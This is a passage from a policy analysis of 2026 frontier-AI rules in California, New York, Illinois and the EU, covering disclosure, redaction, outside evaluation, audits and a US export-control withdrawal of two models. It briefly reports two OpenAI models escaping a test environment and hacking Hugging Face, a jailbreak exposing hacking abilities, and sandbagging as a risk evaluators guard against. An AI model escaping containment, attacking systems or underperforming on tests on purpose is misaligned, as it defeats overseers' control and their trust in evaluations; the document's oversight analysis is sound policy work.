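That month, OpenAI also asked California for stricter rules, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. Two of its models had recently escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could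 both protect OpenAI from smaller competitors and be necessary for safety. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, but now argued that the law should do more than make developers describe their own practices.

### Blocking a model without a standard

In June 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw two models, a step that none of the state laws provides for. It used export controls, which Congress designed mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries.

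On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, even its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had no way to block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

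Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around the model's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that could expose its hacking abilities. It said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases.

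Anthropic clearly had an interest in playing down the problem, and Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence services. The order's legal basis was more unusual. Commerce relied partly on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown says the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also indicated in three advisory opinions that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

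Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that "is-informed" letters are routine for semiconductor shipments to China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reported that Commerce issued the letter without an interagency review, and that a senior official told Congress none was required.

On 26 June, the department exempted some "trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Without a published test, outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had become safer, the original concern had been mistaken, or the order had been part of the administration's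 wider dispute with Anthropic.

The action also affected a company that had received no such order. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government approved a broad release in July. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary programme for sharing models with the government and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need permission in practice. The Center is a liberal think tank, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the political right, reaches the same conclusion.

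The June order was in one respect a heavier burden on developers than any of the four laws, because they could not prepare for it. A developer can read SB 53 or the Code of Practice before training a model and work out what it will have to do. The June order did not cite training compute, and even the strictest safety framework would not have guaranteed that a model stayed on the market.

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The European Commission's power to request a model's withdrawal at least has a statutory basis and a procedure, whereas the American programme still has no public rules. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but had not released it by mid-October,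 so it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

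## What must be published, and what may be withheld?

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish its safety framework and a transparency report on each frontier model it releases. The developer must also send California a confidential summary of the risks from using its models in-house. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers send the full documents to the AI Office and publish shortened versions at most. Developers may remove sensitive passages from what they publish, so it matters whether anyone outside the company can read the originals.

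### California's three documents

The framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a transparency report covers just one. The developer must publish the report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report can be part of a system card, the long document about a model's abilities and risks that many companies already publish. The developer explains in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so a company that updates its model every few weeks has a reason to require a large change.

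Published summaries of SB 53 differ on who must report on risk assessments. The think tank Brookings says developers in general must publish the results, and Gluck says every frontier developer must. AGORA's summary errs in the other direction, mentioning transparency reports only as a duty of large developers.

The statute itself settles the question. In section 22757.12(c)(1), the California Legislature requires every frontier developer to publish seven basic facts: its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Only large frontier developers must add the material in paragraph (c)(2), which consists of summaries of:

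- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- other steps they took to follow their framework for this model

The division makes sense because developers carry out these assessments under a safety framework, which smaller developers don't need to have. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee likewise describes the smaller developers' document as a "high-level transparency report".

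A company with $60 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could therefore fit its report on one page. This duty is very light for a company with those resources, but it is no heavier if the model is dangerous.

The confidential summary of risks from internal use covers risks that the transparency report can miss, because SB 53 counts a model as deployed only once a third party can use it. Companies often use their most capable models in-house for months before selling them. During those months, the summary may be the only regular account of a model's risks that leaves the company.

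The public can't read these summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act. The statute keeps them separate from the published transparency report, although Gluck describes them as part of it. New York's regulator may pass its equivalent summaries to other government bodies. SB 53 expressly allows officials to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries.

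### Europe's private reports and public summaries

A provider that signs the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office its framework and a "model report" on each systemic-risk model. In the report, the provider describes its risk assessment and safeguards and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office gets the unredacted text and must protect the trade secrets in it.

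Signatories must publish summaries of both documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A published summary of a model report must include a high-level description of the safeguards and the risk assessment results. Signatories may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective if disclosed.

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who sees it |
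|---|---|---|---|
| California safety framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | Public, with redactions |
| California transparency report: basic facts | All frontier developers | By the day of release | Public, with redactions |
| California transparency report: risk summaries | Large frontier developers | By the day of release | Public, with redactions |
| California internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
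| EU framework | Code signatories | Within five business days of adopting or changing it | AI Office, in full |
| EU model report | Code signatories | Normally by the day of release | AI Office, in full |
| EU public summaries | Code signatories, where necessary | No fixed date | Public, with removals |

The public can therefore expect to see more information in California than in Europe, although the EU's AI Office can expect to see more than any California official.

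### Redaction in California

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

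Suppose a framework says the company will add safeguards once a model scores above 60% on a test of biological knowledge. The company replaces the number and the name of the test with a note that it has withheld a testing threshold for public safety. Readers then know what kind of information is missing and why, but they can't tell whether the threshold was strict or so high that no model would ever reach it.

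The developer first decides which redactions are "necessary", and SB 53 has no procedure for appealing that decision. Members of the public can't sue over a redaction, but they can complain to the attorney general. The attorney general could argue that a document with needless redactions doesn't comply with the law, and seek a penalty from a large developer. But to argue this, the attorney general would need to know what the developer had removed.

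SB 53 does not require the developer to file the unredacted text with the state. The attorney general would have to obtain it through general investigative powers or a lawsuit, though it should still exist because of the five-year retention rule. An employee who manages these risks could also report a suspected violation, with legal protection against retaliation. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

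A company can also avoid redaction by never writing down the sensitive details. SB 53 asks for summaries of risk assessments, and summaries leave things out. If the company writes only that it "tests models for biological risk", it has no redaction to explain. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

### Documents before and after the law

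METR reviewed Anthropic risk reports from before and after SB 53 took effect, which allows a comparison. The reports, in which the company makes its case for how dangerous its current models are, go well beyond the summaries that the statute requires.

The practice of showing an outsider the full text is older than the law. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage human work, and METR's review covered the redactions. Anthropic again shared an unredacted version of its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) thought that report generally presented its evidence clearly.

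Another of Anthropic's reports from that month got a worse review. METR (2026) concluded that its section on the risks from automated R&D, meaning AI systems that do AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

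That section also shows that a company can withhold a lot without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that the section contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. Anthropic summarised the results without publishing the underlying material. A duty to describe redactions doesn't help much when evidence is withheld this way.

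OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 likewise described METR's evaluation of the model in 2025, before any law required large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had redacted from its account of that evaluation, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said none of the redacted material had affected METR's conclusions.

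Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a summary of an evaluation by METR (2026). METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days of access for its own tests. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording.

SB 53 mostly requires these two companies to do what they were already doing. It may matter more for developers that used to publish little. In its reviews, METR judges how good an argument is and doesn't check the documents against the statute's list, so we can't use the reviews to determine whether companies are publishing everything the law requires.

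Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows these documents closely, was pleasantly surprised by Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he credits the company with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. His favourable view depends on presuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version cannot check.

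METR could check part of what Anthropic published, because Anthropic had also shared a private version. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

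The public sentence wasn't false, since it was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But a factor of two was also close to the company's own early-warning threshold, and readers of the public version didn't know how close Anthropic believed it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

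### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published that review alongside a much larger investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided internal data on training methods, computing power and unreleased models, and METR interviewed Anthropic's staff. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing the research, though with substantial uncertainty.

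METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. However, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster.

Without the redacted evidence, outside readers cannot form their own estimate and can only decide how much to trust METR's judgement. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have estimated a factor of 1.4, or 3, from the same data.

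The loss is greatest on the question of whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A sceptic who thinks a chip shortage will soon slow the company down can't find out whether METR examined that possibility carefully and rejected it or hardly considered it.

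An agreement between METR and Anthropic governed these redactions. SB 53 did not apply, because METR's assessment is not one of the documents it requires. The agreement allowed METR to reveal whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In this respect, readers got more than SB 53 requires. A developer redacting its own report under the statute must describe the kind of material it removed, but not how much its conclusions depend on that material.

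### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

Security is the easiest reason to accept for withholding information. A full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards could also teach criminals to do it, and a detailed plan of a company's computer defences would help a thief. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives misuse by malicious actors as one reason for withholding safety information. Another is that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

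The commercial reason for redacting is harder to assess when the risk is the speed of AI progress itself. If Anthropic has found a training method that doubles its pace of progress, the best evidence of the acceleration may also show how to reproduce it. Rivals could then speed up too, worsening the problem that METR was investigating. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead and revenue, and an outsider can't tell which of them a company with no competitors would have made.

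That defence is much weaker for the statement Anthropic left out in August, that it might have exceeded a factor of two. The statement disclosed no technical method. It could have alarmed people or embarrassed the company, but SB 53 lists neither as a ground for redaction.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues for publishing evidence as well as verdicts. Cotra considers the science of how humans might lose control of AI too immature for anyone to simply certify a company as safe. An evaluator's verdict depends on difficult judgement calls, and other scientists need the evidence to make their own.

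Cotra expects publication to bring three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety practices, which they now learn about mainly from public documents because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could help write safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Cotra accepts some limits on what is published. When METR investigated the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, it published its methodology but not its prompts or code.

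Both sides have a good point, but about different information. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards could do immediate harm. Publishing a risk threshold, an error margin or a company's doubts about its own estimate seems much less likely to do harm, and readers need these details to tell a careful assessment from a careless one.

### Confidential readers

A company can also show the full evidence to a few people who agree to keep it secret. The EU's Code requires companies to show it to the AI Office. California could do the same by requiring developers to file their unredacted documents with the Office of Emergency Services, which already has a confidential channel for the internal-use summaries. This would add little paperwork, since developers must keep the full text anyway. The state office would need secure storage and staff who could understand the documents.

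In the United States, private evaluators have mostly filled this role, on terms they negotiate with the companies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access like its own employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Still, the company chooses its evaluators, so those who want to be invited back have some reason to be agreeable.

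On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted text of METR's assessment. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later. White (2026) accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that withholding the information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

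Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, the committee will still need someone to help it interpret evidence that left METR and Anthropic's own researchers uncertain.

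## Must models be tested, and does anyone outside check?

Outsiders can evaluate a frontier model or audit the company that developed it. A model evaluation measures what the model can do, for instance by giving it hacking tasks. A compliance audit checks whether the company followed the law and its own safety framework, mostly by examining records and interviewing staff.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to give each new model 200 hacking tasks before release and to hold back any model that solves more than 100. The latest model solves 90. An evaluator would ask whether it would have solved 130 with better tools. An auditor would ask whether staff ran all 200 tasks before release and who approved the result. Since the auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, a company that promised little can pass with a dangerous model, and one that skipped half the tasks can fail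 even if its model is harmless.

The EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluators for most new advanced models, but no outside audit. Of the two, Illinois will require only an outside audit, starting in 2028. California and New York require neither.

### Europe's duty to test

*Article 55* requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model, such as by trying to trick it into helping with a weapon. The Act does not specify particular tests or a pass mark.

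The Act also lets providers do the testing themselves. *Recital 114*, an explanatory note that precedes the Act's articles and is reproduced on a European Commission page, calls for evaluation, particularly before a model's first release, through "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate.

The Code of Practice is much more detailed. Signatories must evaluate each model for at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large numbers of people. They choose the methods, which must suit the model and the risk. A set of written questions about virology takes few resources to run but tests only what a model knows. In a "human uplift" study, some volunteers attempt a task with the model and others without it, so researchers can measure how much it helps. Signatories must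 also do some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.

The results must be reproducible, statistically sound and a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. This can be demanding. In the example above, the model solved 45% of 200 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of the hacking problems that matter, the model's true success rate could plausibly be from 38% to 52%, so the company can't be sure the rate is below its own limit of 50%. With 20 tasks, the range would be about 23% to 67%.

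A larger sample doesn't help if the testers fail to bring out the model's full abilities. Signatories must therefore use at least as much skill in bringing them out as the criminals they are worried about would. They must also give the model tools similar to those its customers will have, and guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

Under the Code, testers also need suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. If a model refuses every dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do if someone removed the refusals. They also need enough computing power, engineering support and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

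### When Europe requires outside evaluators

A signatory must have both its own staff and independent outside evaluators test the model. An evaluator is independent only if it doesn't depend on the signatory for its finances, operations or management, and the signatory doesn't control its conclusions. Evaluators need expertise in the risk being tested, experience of testing models and good information security. The signatory may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of their tests without their permission.

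There are two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. The reference is normally an earlier model from the same company, since the company must know it in detail. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must have no reason to think it could cause harm in a materially different way.

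This exception mostly applies to smaller and cheaper versions of existing models. A company that has put its best model through the full process can release a reduced version without hiring evaluators again, but next year's more capable model won't qualify. The weakness is that any model released before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, even if no outsider ever tested it. This matters less each year, because models no more capable than those of mid-2025 are now well behind the frontier.

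The other exception is for a provider that can't find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then explain to the AI Office why the search failed, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A provider that offered unattractive terms might receive no applications, so the AI Office would have to judge whether the search was serious.

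After a model's release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to a version with fewer safeguards, unless the model falls under the first exception. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

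The Code's 20 days are twice what METR had for its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, so following the Code closely could require companies to give evaluators more time than they have been used to. The difference doesn't show that Anthropic fell short of the Code, because the 20 days are only an example and a company can use several evaluators.

The think tank interface called mandatory outside assessment arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting of the Code. According to CSIS, industry objected that it went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Industry was right about the Act, which lets providers choose whether to use outside evaluators. But a provider that dislikes the rule can decline to sign the Code and try to persuade the AI Office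 that its internal testing is good enough.

### No prescribed test in the states

SB 53 doesn't require any particular test. A large frontier developer only has to follow its own framework and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may lawfully use none unless its framework promised otherwise. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, confirms that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. New York's final law takes the same approach to outside evaluators, as does Illinois's, apart from its audit provision.

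It can be reasonable to leave tests out of a statute, because a benchmark stops being informative once every new model passes it, and legislators could take years to replace it. But companies have not always tested much voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so the index doesn't show how companies behave under it. The law now makes it easier to notice when a large developer has used no outside evaluators, but pressure to use them has to come from customers, journalists or the company's own promises.

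### Illinois's audit, step by step

The audit clause in Illinois's SB 315 applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A frontier developer whose revenue passes $500 million during 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and have to hire an auditor from 1 April. It must then do so every year.

The duty to have a safety framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started that week would have almost nothing to examine. The Illinois General Assembly set a deadline for publishing a report once it is finished, but did not set one for completing it. The first public reports may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

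The Illinois act's audit clause covers only the section that contains it. That section includes the safety framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use, the ban on misleading statements and the rules on redaction. Incident reporting, registration and whistleblower protection are in other sections. An auditor would still have to check whether the company followed its own plan for responding to incidents, because the framework must include one. Lawyers have described the audit's scope too broadly. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations, and the law firm Cooley describes it in similar terms.

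The company chooses its own auditor and doesn't need the state's approval. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring such people. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but whether and how much it pays can't depend on the result.

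An Illinois auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act, and so could check whether a redaction was necessary. This partly solves a problem found in California, where no outsider has a routine right to see what a company removed. To protect its secrets, the company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The clause doesn't mention access to the model itself, and the auditor doesn't have to test it.

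**The report.** The auditor must write a report that covers:

- whether the company has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improvement
- the company's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to run them and given them real authority
- the people who carried out the audit, any conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages such conflicts
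- the methods and the kinds of information reviewed

The lead auditor must sign it.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If either office asks to see the report, the company can still redact it. The audit clause gives officials no right to an unredacted report, though legislators evidently expected them to obtain some, because another part of the act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests.

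A company that fails to have an audit faces the act's usual civil penalties. A bad report isn't itself a violation, but the deviations it describes may well be, and Cooley warns that such reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court. The attorney general would have a considerable advantage over relying on press reports and whistleblowers, but the company would also have a reason to want a mild report.

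### How audit clauses disappeared, and survived in Illinois

CSIS reports that legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. The requirement would have applied from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists its removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

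The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. These were positions on the whole bill, and the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update them after the latest amendments.

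New York's RAISE Act also lost an audit requirement, although accounts differ on when. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the state initially passed the requirement, which then quietly disappeared during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. CSIS reports only that the requirement was in the initial bill, met fierce opposition and was missing from the law the governor signed.

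The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, already contained the clause in its final form. Eight days later the bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Anthropic told WIRED that the bill would help "establish a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet" (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*). A month earlier, OpenAI had backed another Illinois bill and Anthropic had opposed it, Fortune (2026) reported. That bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue, so supporting it did not expose either company to their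 lawsuits.

The main opponents were trade associations. NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress objected to the audits. The Chamber of Progress, which lists Google, Apple and Amazon among its partners, told WIRED that the bill would force companies to expose sensitive systems.

Support from two leading developers probably helped the clause survive, since opponents could no longer speak for the whole industry. Legislators had also made the clause easier to accept. The news site Capitol Wolf reported that amendments moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028, and that they followed requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

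Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits. A bill in Michigan would also require them, but CSIS describes it as far from approval and thinks legislators might drop the requirement there too.

### Are there enough auditors, and what standard would they use?

NetChoice's veto request, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos, 2026), makes the fullest case against the audit clause. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Bos argues that none exist for frontier model safety. There is also no licence or certificate to show who is qualified. In Bos's view, companies would face penalties for failing to find auditors who don't exist yet.

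CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) raises the same objection and proposes that Illinois, before requiring audits, study whether independent verification of AI systems is feasible. Virginia has told a state agency to do such a study, including whether objective measures exist and whether the state could license the verifiers.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers the objection weak. The audits begin almost 18 months after the governor signed the law, which it thinks is enough time to prepare, and the requirement should encourage firms to develop the missing expertise. It also points out that the auditor only has to verify that a company followed its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to decide how capable a model is or whether the safeguards are adequate, the questions experts disagree on most.

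This last reply answers much of Bos's argument, because the auditor can measure a company against the requirements in the act and the promises in the framework. Auditors in other fields already know how to check whether a company carried out a procedure on the date it claims. But the act leaves open how much checking is enough. One auditor might rerun some of the company's tests, while another might read the test logs and interview two managers. Both could sign a report of substantial compliance, and readers would have to compare the methods to see which report was stronger evidence.

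Audits and evaluations are also harder to separate in practice than in the statute. Cooley expects auditors to examine "complex judgments" about model safety and whether safeguards work. Whether they have to will depend on how companies write their frameworks. A generalist can check a promise such as "We run these 200 tasks before release". If a company promises in its framework to release a model only when its safeguards are "adequate", the auditor must either assess the safeguards or just record that a manager called them adequate. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites "we may also solicit external expert input" as wording too vague to audit. It suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

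A shortage of auditors seems less likely to last, because they will have so few clients. CSIS, citing data from the research group Epoch AI, counted only three known models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, all from OpenAI and xAI. Other companies may have crossed the threshold since, but a few competent audit firms could still serve them all.

The closest precedent so far for an Illinois audit is METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff, much as an auditor would, but mainly to find out how quickly the company's models were improving. An Illinois auditor would require similar access to records, but would compare them with the company's written promises.

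### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

Having few clients makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. An audit firm with three AI clients would lose a third of its income from AI audits if one of them left, and the Illinois act lets a company choose a different auditor every year. A company that disliked a critical report could look for a more lenient firm. The ban on result-based fees wouldn't prevent this, because the auditor would be paid in full for the critical report but might not get another contract.

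The ban on financial interests clearly covers owning shares in the company being audited. It is less clear whether it covers an auditor that also sells consulting services to that company or gets most of its income from that company. The EU's Code is stricter, at least on paper, because an outside evaluator must not depend financially on the provider. The Illinois act also sets no penalty for a careless or dishonest auditor, since its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

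Supporters can reply that the act makes a dishonest audit risky in other ways. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must disclose methods and conflicts of interest and will be mostly public. If a whistleblower or a serious accident later revealed violations the auditor had missed, the auditing firm's reputation, on which much of its business depends, would suffer.

The rules are also stricter than those for the voluntary reviews companies now commission. Anthropic could have vetoed one of METR's reviews this year or redacted any part of it. An Illinois developer must publish the auditor's report even if it is embarrassing, and can redact it only on grounds listed in the act, such as trade secrets or public safety.

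Illinois could remove much of the remaining conflict of interest by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a common fund. It already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of running the law, so it could collect audit fees the same way. The companies would still pay, but an auditor would no longer need to please them to be hired again. But a state agency with little experience of frontier AI would have to judge which auditors were competent.

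### Federal testing before release

At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models before their release under agreements with developers. CSIS reports that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. CAISI assesses the models' capabilities and what they mean for national security.

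The White House briefly considered a stricter condition for releasing models than anything in the state laws. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then said the administration was studying an order under which models with significant security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe".

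President Trump's June order was much weaker. Under its voluntary programme, companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is about 21 business days, close to the period appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code, but a company can offer less or decline. Declining may be difficult in practice, given that the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models the same month.

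Government testers have an advantage over private ones because they don't depend on the developer for income and may be able to use classified knowledge about weapons. Private evaluators usually have to use substitutes, and the Code lists such "proxy evaluations" among its acceptable methods. But CAISI's tests are not compliance audits, so they can show that a model is good at hacking without showing whether its developer ran the tests it had promised or obeyed its own limits.

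Federal testing in its present form can't replace the Illinois audit. The act lets a developer follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the federal standard must also require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Those audits would have to cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit does not. Congress isn't bound by these conditions, and the Trump administration has asked it for a light-touch law that would override state AI laws. Such a law could abolish the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

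## How well must models and their weights be protected?

A company that sells access to a frontier model usually keeps the weights on servers it controls. Customers send requests and receive answers, so the company can filter dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere without these safeguards. The thief can also alter the copy to stop it refusing harmful requests, and the company cannot recall it.

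The EU requires "adequate" cybersecurity for systemic-risk models, and its Code of Practice lists measures that providers should take. The three states require large frontier developers to describe how they protect weights and then to do what they described. None of the four laws sets a fixed level of security.

### What a thief gains

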